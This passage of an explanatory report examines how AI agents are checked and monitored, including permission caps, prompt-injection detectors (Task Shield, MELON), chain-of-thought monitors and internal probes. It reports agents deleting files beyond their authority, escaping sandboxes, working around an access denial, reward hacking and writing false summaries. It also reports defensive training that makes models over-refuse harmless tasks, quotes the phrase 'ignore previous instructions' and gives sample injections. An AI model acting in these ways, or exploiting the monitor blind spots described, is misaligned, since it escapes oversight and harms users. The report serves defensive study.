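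None of this shows that agents leak this way. The same researchers looked for the leak in 80 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none, so the true rate on that task is below about 3.7%, with 95% confidence.

The impossibility result also depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant wrote in its chain of thought that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. A person would reasonably treat this as evidence of a leak, but the definition would still count an alarm as false because the run by itself complies. A monitor that tolerates some false alarms can therefore be useful. Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file is an extreme example, since it prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

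A developer who wants fewer false alarms can compare runs, either live or in a later audit. Because a model's output varies at random, the comparison gives statistical evidence, not certainty. Pandey and colleagues also suggest preventing the leak by generating the offer from the list of free slots alone, so that the reasons cannot influence it. This requires an extra run and rules out any legitimate use the reasons might have had.

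Secrecy is hard to enforce even when the check controls every file and connection. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could let an untrusted program work on confidential data and be sure that it passed the data to nobody else. Blocking all unauthorized access is not enough, because the program may hide information in output it is allowed to produce, such as the bill for the service, which the program's owner has to see. A strict format can limit the hidden information to a few bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. Isolating the program completely would work but is usually impractical. Similarly, an office assistant that is allowed to email the team can put confidential data in an email. A check can limit the recipients and the amount of data leaked more easily than it can prevent the leak entirely.

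### Harm built from permitted steps

Suppose a company allows its agent to pay invoices of up to $500 each. The check tests each payment separately, so it allows forty payments of $500, which total $20,000.

A cumulative cap closes this gap. If the agent may spend at most $2,000 a day, the check allows four payments of $500 and blocks the fifth. The cap is a safety property because any violation occurs at a specific payment. But it has to cover the right period and the right agents. A daily cap of $2,000 still allows $20,000 in ten days, and five agents with separate caps could spend $10,000 in one day.

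The check also needs a rule for what counts against a quota. *Agenra* (2026) describes a reference monitor that deducts an authorized call from its quota even if the tool then fails or the outcome is unknown. This is the cautious choice for payments, because a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through. If that attempt didn't count against the quota, a retry could take the agent over the cap.

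Pandey and colleagues tested a cumulative limit on a live agent. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, worked on a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed on its own but the total was limited. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a guard that tracked the total, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the gap in the per-action check causes harm only when an agent would exceed the limit.

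A cap works when somebody can name the quantity to add up, but often the steps differ in kind. An agent might make a confidential file available outside the company by reading it, putting it in an archive, creating a link to the archive and emailing the link. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that permissions apply to single operations while harm appears in outcomes, so a user could approve dozens of operations without approving the result. Huang points to software tools that ask users to approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which includes such combined workflows among its 20 test scenarios, likewise concludes that enforcement has to consider the task and how actions combine.

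A check can apply this idea by authorizing the state a call would produce. It records what has happened so far, determines what would become true if the proposed call succeeded, and blocks the call if the policy forbids that state. In the example, it would block the step that made the confidential file accessible to an outsider.

The developer of one such check compared it with simpler policies in a pilot of 24 runs on simulated email, remote login, code-hosting and payment services. The pilot paired four attacks with four similar but legitimate tasks and ran all eight under each policy.

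| Policy | Attacks that reached the forbidden result | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Each call judged alone | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Resulting state judged | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The check on single calls stopped none of the attacks, because the model abandoned the fourth one without the policy intervening.

The pilot is too small to prove much. If attacks succeeded half the time against the state-based check, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four failed. If the two checks were equally good, there would be a 1 in 7 chance that all three successes among the eight attack runs occurred under the same check. The developer also wrote both the attacks and the rules. The pilot does show that a check on the resulting state can be built and can stop attacks its designer anticipated, without blocking four closely related tasks.

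A better experiment would use many more attacks and keep the model's behavior constant. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) does this with 128 attacked scenarios and 16 harmless ones. After the model reads the attacker's text, the researchers record its next request once and replay it under four policies. Any difference in the outcome of that step then comes from the policy and not from random variation in the model. The researchers leave what the model does after a refusal out of the paired comparison, because it can differ between policies.

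### Harm inside permitted content

No cap can detect a payment for a worthless service. If the agent pays an approved supplier $400 for a market study, the payment is below both limits, and the tool call is the same whether the study is excellent or copied from a website. The best remedy is to compare what arrived with what the company ordered, but this relies on evidence from outside the call and usually happens after the company has paid.

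The same problem affects messages. *APEX* (2026) describes a check that, before the agent reads anything untrusted, fixes which effects the task authorizes and which information may determine their details. No attacks succeeded against it on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. Its guarantee does not cover harm that occurs when the user has authorized both the action and the use of the information. For example, a user might ask the agent to answer an email using the contents of a thread that an attacker wrote. *APEX* attributes this gap to the user's own authorization and leaves it to a policy written for that task.

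In *AgentTrust* (2026), Yang divides threats into two types. A lexical threat has a recognizable pattern, such as a command that erases a whole disk, so a fixed rule can catch it. A semantic threat looks like a harmless action but differs from it in purpose, destination or content. For example, an agent may read a stored password to debug a failing program, and a hijacked agent may run the same command to steal the password.

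Yang tested an existing set of 170 rules on 189 new actions, then added rules for cloud services and related systems. Language models judged the same actions. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were exactly correct in some of the eight categories. Yang classifies the first five as semantic and the sixth as mixed.

| Category | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
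|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| Software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| System monitoring | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Outgoing network traffic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Build and deployment | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Cloud accounts and secrets | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| All eight categories | 48 | 56 | 85 |

The three strongest judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2% overall, and two weaker ones scored 75.7% and 69.8%. The original rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. But the rules outscored the best judge on more familiar material, with 95.4% against 91.0% on 630 actions from an earlier benchmark.

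Yang concludes that no number of rules can handle semantic threats, because adding rules did not improve results in the semantic categories. But only three of the five categories that the table classes as semantic showed no improvement. The other two, network traffic and build systems, improved by 13 and 12 points.

Like a fixed rule, a judge that is given only the command cannot tell two identical commands apart. Judges can do better only when the call or its context differs, such as in where the data is going, and a rule that uses data labels could account for some of those differences too. Yang's rules match patterns in text, so the experiment is good evidence against relying on pattern matching but weaker evidence against fixed rules in general.

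### Work left undone

If the assistant never sends the summary, there is no tool call to check. An agent that does nothing exercises no authority, so it meets Li and Zhao's restraint condition and fails only on competence. A check that tests only restraint will therefore pass an agent that neglects its work.

If the summary has a deadline, a monitor can detect that it is missing. The monitor can then alert the employee, although it cannot write the summary. Some monitors can insert actions, such as a reminder or a request to another agent, as well as stop them. Researchers have proved that these monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Even so, someone has to specify in advance what the agent must do and by when.

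Poor work is harder to catch than missing work. An assistant could send a summary on time and leave out the one document that mattered. Neither a deadline nor a rule about recipients would catch this. Lampson considered the same problem in programs that customers hire and saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program itself. But he noted that a customer who gets bad work has the output as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. A company can therefore test a sample of an agent's work against the source material. This may show that the work is bad, but not whether the agent held back deliberately, because an agent that lacks the ability can produce the same output.

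### Authority that nobody specified

A check compares an action with the grant, and users rarely write a complete grant. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. Li and Zhao list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an open problem, including how much a system may infer and how much someone must declare.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when users don't state limits. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are trash, and another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest, but three of the four products in the example deleted the backup. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, all on harmless requests that an agent could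 complete without exceeding its authority.

Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in whether the prompt states what the user has agreed to. On matched scenarios, Claude Code took unauthorized actions in 17.1% of runs without this statement and in none with it. For every model the researchers compared across products, removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

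This seems to conflict with *FORTIS*, in which models often exceeded limits stated in their prompts. The difference may lie in what the prompts contained. Qu and colleagues gave the agent a short statement of consent for the specific task, while *FORTIS* gave it a more general document and scored it more strictly. Telling the agent specifically what it is permitted to do seems to help a great deal, which also supports Li and Zhao's view that much overreach comes from missing information.

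The product around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 1.1% in one product and 27.7% in another. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behavior, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to lead an agent to do too much, so ordinary work would probably produce lower rates. Qu and colleagues also turned off the products' permission checks, so their figures show how many such actions a check would have to catch, not how many it would miss.

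The best way to handle unspecified authority is to treat an action as forbidden unless someone has allowed it. If nobody has said that the agent may delete a file, the check pauses the deletion and requests permission. OpenHands' low rates suggest that this works, but it brings back the interruptions that automated checks were meant to remove. A reviewer model can infer some of the missing limits, but the protection then depends on how accurate its inferences are.

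### Effects that appear later

A check allows or blocks an action before it takes effect, based on what is known at that moment. Suppose the office assistant changes the archive folder's settings so that anyone with a link can open new files. The change exposes none of the existing files. Weeks later, a colleague saves a contract there and it is exposed, but the colleague's action does not go through the agent's check. Installing software raises the same difficulty, as Yang points out, because the call contains the package's name but not what its code will do.

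The right policy can help a check catch some of these effects before they happen. The check can treat changes to permissions, schedules, installed software and the agent's own memory as serious even when they do no immediate damage. It can also keep its record between sessions, so that a note the agent saved from an untrusted document is still treated as untrusted in a later session. A check on the resulting state could refuse the folder setting if its record included who will be able to open future files.

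That condition is hard to meet. The 24-run pilot's developer warns that the most dangerous failure may be a fact missing from the record, because the check would then approve a state that only appears safe. Effects that depend on other people are even harder to include in the record. If the assistant quotes an outdated price in an email, the loss depends on whether a customer accepts it, which can't be predicted from a record of files and permissions.

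### The office assistant's five failures

A check with an ordinary policy stops two of the five failures introduced earlier. A rule on recipients or a label on the data blocks the email that the planted instruction would trigger, and a check that covers every login rejects the administrator credential.

The mistaken deletion and the dishonest user both require a better policy. If the employee's request includes removing duplicates, a simple rule will let the assistant delete the price list it has mistaken for a duplicate. A better rule requires the check to confirm that another copy exists before allowing the deletion. The employer can stop the dishonest user's deletion with a retention rule that overrides the user's request, provided somebody has identified which records the rule must protect.

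The misleading summary gets past even a good policy on actions because it goes to the right people, contains only information they are allowed to see, and arrives on time.

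## How are an agent's inputs, reasoning and internal activity inspected?

A rule on recipients can stop the email that forwards the client list. Inspecting the assistant's inputs, written reasoning or internal activity may reveal the planted instruction, or its influence, before the assistant proposes the email.

### Scanning what the agent reads

The earliest chance to catch the planted instruction is when the assistant opens the document. An injection classifier reads the text before the assistant does and estimates whether it contains instructions aimed at an AI. The classifier can be a small language model trained on examples of injected and ordinary text, or a large general-purpose model prompted to judge whether the text is malicious. If the classifier flags the text, the harness can stop the run, remove the text or, as in Claude Code's auto mode, add a warning.

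Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, tested one classifier of each kind on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. The agent ran on GPT-4o. The small classifier, built on the DeBERTa model, raised false alarms on 61.9% of harmless tasks, while GPT-4o used as a detector raised none. Each detector missed at least a fifth of the injections. This figure is inferred from how often the agent finished the user's task despite an injection, since an alarm would have ended the run.

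Missing an injection at this stage often does no harm, because the agent may ignore the instruction anyway. Attacks succeeded 16.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 2.6% with the DeBERTa classifier and 1.3% with the GPT-4o detector, averaged over four ways of wording the injection. Lost work was a bigger problem than missed attacks. A detector reacts to an injection whether or not the agent would have followed it, so agents under attack completed about 21% of their tasks, down from 69%.

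Tests like these may overstate how well classifiers perform. Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers on prompt injection and found that 14 of the 37 attack papers used automated search to write the injected text, while the tests of defenses still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

Reading the text alone is also not enough to tell whether an instruction is an attack. Manuals, to-do lists and handover notes contain many instructions, and "forward the client list to the address below" could be a legitimate one. In the office example, it is an attack because the employee asked for something else.

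### Does the step serve the user's task?

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, therefore replace the question of whether an instruction is harmful with the question of whether it helps the user. A language model does the checking. From the employee's message it extracts a list of tasks: archive the old files and email the team a summary. Whenever a tool returns text, or the assistant writes a message or proposes a tool call, the checker extracts every instruction it finds there, including implied ones. It then gives each instruction e a score between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each user task t, and adds the scores. The instruction fails if

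Σ ContributesTo(e, t) = 0.

Moving a 2019 report to the archive contributes to the first task. Forwarding the client list to a stranger doesn't contribute to either task, so its total is zero. The shield adds an alert to the document's text that identifies the instruction, explains the risk and repeats the user's tasks. If the assistant still proposes the email, the shield blocks the call and prompts the assistant to reconsider. The shield is partly intent-based control because it also checks the assistant's messages, so their wording can change the verdict.

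The threshold of zero is lenient, since an instruction passes if the checker detects even a faint connection to the task. This allows intermediate steps, such as looking up a colleague's address, but makes the result depend heavily on the checker's judgment. Open-ended requests are even harder to check. If a user says "complete my to-do list," the list supplies the tasks, so the checker has to accept instructions from it.

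On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the most successful attack wording worked in 47.7% of cases without the shield and 2.1% with it. The agent also completed more of the user's tasks under attack, 69.8% with the shield and 50.1% without, because the shield redirected it to those tasks. The shield was weakest in banking, where 6.3% of attacks still succeeded. Under two milder attacks, it made little difference to the overall completion rate but lowered the rate on travel tasks by four to six percentage points. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once. They also used the same model as agent and checker, so text that misleads the agent may well mislead the checker too.

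### Rerunning the agent without the request

The defense that Zhu and colleagues propose, MELON, doesn't ask a model to judge relevance. An agent that is doing the user's work needs the user's request to decide on its next step, whereas a hijacked agent would take the same step without it. Let T be the request, A the agent's earlier actions, O the text that its tools have returned and a the next action. After a successful injection,

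P(a | T, A, O) ≈ P(a | O).

MELON tests for this by running the model twice at each step. The original run includes everything, and in the office example the model proposes to email the client list to an outside address. The masked run omits the employee's request and the assistant's earlier actions. The model receives only the combined text its tools have returned and a neutral prompt to summarize it and carry out any instructions in it. If the files contain no instructions, the model should write a summary and call no tools. When they contain the planted line, it proposes to email the client list to the same address.

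MELON then turns each tool call into a short description, converts the descriptions into vectors and measures how similar they are. It raises an alarm if any call c in the original run and any call h from the masked runs satisfy

sim(c, h) > 0.8.

For emails, the check compares only the recipients, not the body. Here the recipients match, so the run stops before the email is sent. Moving a 2019 report would not match anything, because without the employee's request nothing prompts the model to move files.

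MELON compares each new call with every call the masked runs have produced so far. This is necessary because the assistant may finish archiving before it acts on the planted instruction, while the masked run has no other work and acts on it at once. MELON leaves the model's prose out of the comparison because two runs can propose the same email but describe it differently. When Zhu and colleagues included the prose, the attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.3%. A tool call in the masked run is not enough to raise an alarm, since many injections trigger a call there but fail to divert an agent that has a task to do.

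The table shows results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo with the most successful attack wording. The two teams used similar wording but ran their tests separately, so each has its own baseline.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, in tests by Zhu and colleagues | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 8.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o as detector | 2.5 | 11.1 |
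| MELON | 1.0 | 32.9 |
| MELON, with the user's request repeated | 1.3 | 52.5 |
| None, in tests by Jia and colleagues | 47.7 | 50.1 |
| Task Shield | 2.1 | 69.8 |

Much of the difference in completed work probably comes from what happens after an alarm. The classifiers and MELON end the run, whereas Task Shield lets the agent continue. MELON's test does not require ending the run, so a developer could combine the test with a milder response.

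MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0% when there was no attack. It raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues classify these as security risks rather than errors. The risk is real, but the user did authorize the work, and MELON can't distinguish outside instructions the user asked the agent to follow from those a stranger planted. FIDES blocked similar banking tasks for much the same reason.

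MELON compares tool calls, so its main gap is attacks that don't need one. Of 66 attacks that got past it on three models, 48 achieved their aim through the agent's written reply alone.

The paper's title describes MELON as "provable," but the proof covers a version that makes many masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt, and averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions score μ on average and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm with n runs is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With n = 100, θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the bound is about 0.0003 (the paper gives 0.00018). A similar bound applies to missed attacks. Both bounds assume that the runs err independently, which is doubtful when all hundred use the same model to read the same document. The version in the table makes one masked run per step and has no such guarantee.

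### Reading the chain of thought

Suppose the planted instruction gets past the input checks. Before sending the email, the assistant may write in its reasoning that it will forward the client list because of an instruction in the document. Korbak and colleagues give an example of what hijacked agents write: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to." A monitor receives the assistant's reasoning, usually with the user's request and the recent tool calls, and judges whether the agent is pursuing something its user did not ask for. The harness can then block the email, substitute a safer action or pass the case to closer review.

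Inspecting the assistant's reasoning can also distinguish cases in which its actions look identical. Its chain of thought may contain a misreading of the files or a plan to mislead the team.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways this kind of monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, the text may express it in a form nobody else can follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. Omission is the most serious, because even a better monitor can't recover what the agent didn't write. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the text to include the relevant information.

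One reason to inspect a model's written reasoning is that the model cannot do some reasoning without it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Results pass upward through the stack, but a result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only if the model writes something down and reads it back. A long chain of dependent reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. The text serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers. People can usually understand this text because models learn to write from human language.

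The other is propensity, which means that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. Forwarding a list takes little thought, so if a monitor catches the planted instruction in the assistant's reasoning, it is probably because the assistant wrote that reasoning out of habit.

If a model wants to hide its aims, reading its chain of thought offers protection only when the task requires the model to use that text as working memory, because it could otherwise drop the habit of writing its reasoning down. Even then the protection is partial. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model has to write down only some of its reasoning, not necessarily the incriminating part, and that a capable model might disguise what it writes. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, though they think it likely for plans that involve avoiding detection over many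 steps, such as sabotage. There is almost no protection against an agent that could do its damage with a single email, and a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that such an agent is safe.

Both reasons may weaken as models improve. OpenAI found that stronger base models and some architectural changes increase what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able in one AISI test to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

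Developers can watch for such a decline by having a language model score samples of reasoning, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes. The model scores legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to reasoning do better than monitors of actions alone, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. A developer might therefore accept slower answers in exchange for better oversight. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that developers can improve monitorability by training for it directly, although it is unclear whether the gains survive further training.

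If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks safe, the model may learn to produce safer-looking reasoning while making the same decisions. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh this risk against any benefits of the training.

### Training a probe

A probe looks for evidence that need not appear in the text at all. To build one for the planted instruction, researchers would collect thousands of recorded agent steps and label each according to whether the agent was about to follow an injected instruction. They would then run each step through the model and save its internal activity just before the action, as a long list of numbers z. Training finds a weight for each number, together written w, and a constant b, such that

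p = σ(w · z + b)

is close to 1 for the hijacked steps and close to 0 for the others. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers choose a threshold for the alarm, knowing that a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, and measure both rates on steps they kept out of the training. In use, the harness would calculate p before each tool call and hold the email if p was too high.

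The calculation takes little extra computing power because the model computes its internal activity anyway. But the operator needs access to that activity, and a company that uses a model through another firm's service usually does not have it.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays built two probes for inspecting an agent's decisions about tool use. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool call, and the other predicts whether the next call carries low, medium or high risk. They trained the probes on NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset and applied them to two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They averaged each model's internal activity over the last 32 tokens (words or parts of words) before the action. A sparse autoencoder then converted these averages into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people could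 examine them individually.

The miss and false-alarm rates below follow from the counts that Tatsat and Shater publish for steps outside the training data.

| Result (%) | GPT-OSS | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need: misses, among steps that needed a tool | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Tool need: false alarms, among steps that needed none | 23.3 | 31.8 |
| Tool need: correct predictions, among all steps | 75.3 | 71.4 |
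| Risk: accuracy | 90.3 | 88.5 |
| Risk: accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Risk: high-risk calls labeled high | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Risk: other calls labeled high | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The probe's accuracy of about 90% for risk is only slightly better than it would get by labeling every call low-risk, because most calls in the data are low-risk. The last two rows are more informative. They show that the probe detected about 70% of high-risk calls and that about 30% of its high-risk alarms were false.

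These probes also reveal little about intent. They predict the kind of action the agent will take, which the tool call shows a moment later, but not why the agent chose it. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels by keyword, so most lookups count as low risk and outgoing messages as high. The email with the client list and the email with the team's summary would probably both count as high.

The tool-need probe may be more useful because it can detect when an agent fails to make a tool call it needs. A check on actions can't catch this failure because there is no call to examine. When the researchers replayed recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures.

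It is less clear how well probing works on unfamiliar tasks. Without retraining, the GPT-OSS probe was correct 87.7% of the time on a second benchmark, BFCL. But the paper's other figures imply that about 88% of the steps in that benchmark needed a tool, so a probe that always predicted that a tool was needed would have done about as well.

Probes that read the raw internal activity were more accurate on the Nemotron data than probes that read sparse features, but Tatsat and Shater kept the sparse features because an auditor can see which of them set off an alarm. Some of these features make sense, such as the strongest risk features in Gemma, which concern passwords and logins. But one of the strongest in GPT-OSS is labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges," which would not help an auditor much. When the researchers removed the ten strongest tool-need features from GPT-OSS, the probe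 changed its answer on 4 of 10 steps. This shows that the probe relies on those features, but not that the model uses them to decide.

A probe for deception is harder to train because researchers need known examples of a model deceiving someone. They can instruct a model to lie, but its internal activity may differ when it deceives on its own initiative. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying cheating on tests, since they can often check whether a model cheated. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The company, which studies the inner workings of models, built probes that detect the signal while the model is running. The signal can help a monitor detect cheating even if it does not prove the title's claim that the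 model "knows." Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether the same signal appears when an assistant words a summary to mislead its readers.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some of the company's systems and read the code behind its safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and receives the whole conversation: messages from the user, the developer and the assistant, the chain of thought, the tool calls and the tool outputs. It categorizes any suspicious behavior and rates its severity within 30 minutes of the end of a session. Human reviewers see only the sessions it flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

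Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions reached moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. Safety and security teams reviewed all of the moderate-severity sessions. In one case, an agent denied access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop.

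The low number of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, and OpenAI says it cannot yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had reported independently, but employees can report only what they notice. It also had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers this test easier than real use in several respects. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, though 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000 unmonitored sessions.

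### Why detection is not prevention

Suppose the office assistant emails the client list at 10:05 and finishes its other work at 11:00. A monitor that reviews finished sessions might raise an alarm at 11:30, and an investigator might read the alarm at noon. By then the list has been outside the company for almost two hours. Longer sessions increase the delay because the review starts only when the agent stops.

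A late alarm is still useful because the company can cancel a stolen password, restore a deleted file or correct the instructions that led to the problem, as OpenAI did. To prevent the first leak, the monitor must reach a verdict before the tool call runs, so the agent must wait, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI's delay came from how it deployed its monitor. An agent's reasoning can be checked before it acts, because the model writes its chain of thought before the tool call. OpenAI said faster reviews might eventually let it check actions before they happen.

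A monitor also has to be running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its report on the incident, quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), OpenAI states that its reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. This is OpenAI's own counterfactual estimate, but it is consistent with the limits of the March system, whose high coverage figure applied to standard internal coding work. Henry also notes that neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigators' report mentions any examination of the model's internal activity.

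In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was more closely examining the reasoning, tool use and actions of agents in training. By late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system in which probes first check an agent's internal activity, then a model reviews its behavior, another agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. OpenAI says the aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates. This requires fast detection but does not guarantee that the first harmful action will be stopped.

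## When do inputs and reasoning fail to reveal a problem?

A monitor can check every step, finish in time to hold the tool call, and still miss a problem because the evidence it reads contains no sign of it. This can happen for four reasons. The agent may have no bad intent to reveal. A defense against planted instructions may have learned little beyond how attacks are usually worded. The written reasoning may leave out what drove the decision. Training may have taught the model to stop mentioning something it still does.

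### Mistakes made in good faith

When the office assistant deletes the sales team's price list, it might reason in its chain of thought that the file looks like a copy and that the user wants old files cleared away. A monitor searching for a hostile aim will find none, and a probe for deception should not detect anything either, because the assistant believes its reasoning and is not deceiving anyone.

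Evidence e helps to detect a harmful action only if it turns up more often with harmful actions than with harmless ones, that is, if the ratio

P(e | harmful) / P(e | harmless)

is well above 1. A written plan to mislead the team has a high ratio, since honest assistants rarely write such plans. The reasoning behind an honest mistake has a ratio close to 1, because an assistant that is right about a duplicate writes much the same thing as one that is wrong. A more capable monitor doesn't change this as long as it looks only for intent.

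The reasoning can still be useful because it contains an assumption ("it looks like a copy") that a monitor could test by searching for the other copy. UK AISI's definition of monitorability is broad enough to include this kind of check: the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. But a rule at the action boundary could require the same search without using the reasoning. The reasoning mainly shows which fact to check, and only if the assistant wrote the assumption down. If it never occurred to the assistant that other people might use the file, the text contains no assumption to test.

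Overreach often looks just as innocent. Li and Zhao identify three ordinary causes in the *FORTIS* results. A model may choose a tool because it asks for fewer details, treat a request that names several targets as permission for an operation across all of them, or move up to a more powerful tool because the narrow one lacks an optional feature. None of these requires an attacker or a hidden aim. They report that models kept to the least privilege necessary throughout on under 15% of requests. The strict scoring in *FORTIS* probably makes that figure too low, but even a much higher one would leave a lot of overreach that involves no malicious intent. To catch it, a monitor has to compare the tool used with the permissions granted.

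An agent may write a false summary without having planned to. For example, after finishing its work, it may write "now I'll summarize what I did" and then describe a step it skipped as complete. The chain of thought would look the same whether the agent intended to mislead and didn't write that down, or formed no intention and produced the kind of sentence that usually ends a report.

### Defenses that learn how attacks are worded

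The planted instruction in the office example is different because the evidence is in the document, but a defense can still misinterpret that evidence.

Besides running a separate classifier, developers can train the agent's own model to resist injected instructions. They collect texts, label each one as harmless or as an attack, and adjust the model until its responses fit the labels. Training minimizes the average error

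(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the model's response and ℓ measures how badly the response fits the label. Anything in the text that predicts the label will reduce this error, whether or not it is what makes the text an attack. If most of the attacks contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions" or come near the end of the prompt, the model can do well by reacting to the phrase or the position.

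Li and Zhao summarize two studies of models trained this way and argue that this happened. On single prompts, one word associated with attacks raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%. Models rejected harmless reasoning up to 90% of the time if it came late in the prompt, and their accuracy on harmless tasks from unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%. The share of attacks caught fell by 45 to 56 percentage points for two defenses, even though they had learned to rely on different cues.

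The damage was worse when the models worked as agents. The trained models failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The agent had not read any tool output by then, so there was no injection to detect, and the model was reacting to the user's own request. A false alarm later on could also make the task fail. When the agent refused a harmless step, the harness retried, and the same text triggered the same refusal until the agent ran out of time. Timeouts rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

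The same models obeyed attacks that lacked the usual wording. In one case, a retrieved text asked the agent to demonstrate the account-deletion feature for quality testing by removing user 7731. The original model refused, but the model with the extra training deleted the account. It carried out 78% of attacks of this kind. A developer who looked only at a standard benchmark could have seen this model reject more than 90% of attacks.

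Several of these figures are worst cases, as "up to" indicates, but the comparison with the original model still shows that a defense can make an agent both less useful and less safe.

Li and Zhao's results do not support their conclusion that safe action can't be trained into a model at all. The original model refused the same request, with the grant equally absent, by relying on something it had learned in training. The results fit a narrower explanation, that a poor set of examples replaced a rough but useful judgment with a shortcut. A better set might contain the same sentence twice, once from the user and once from a stranger's document, with different labels, so that the model couldn't predict the label from the wording alone. Li and Zhao tested one defense that gave the model a separate role for untrusted input, but it needed somebody to identify the hostile content beforehand, and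 in deployment it did worse than no defense. A better set of examples is a plausible remedy, but their evidence includes no example of it working.

The studies also found that the training shortened the models' chains of thought on harmless tasks, even when the models did not refuse. A defense aimed at the agent's inputs can therefore leave less reasoning for a monitor to read.

### Reasoning that leaves out what matters

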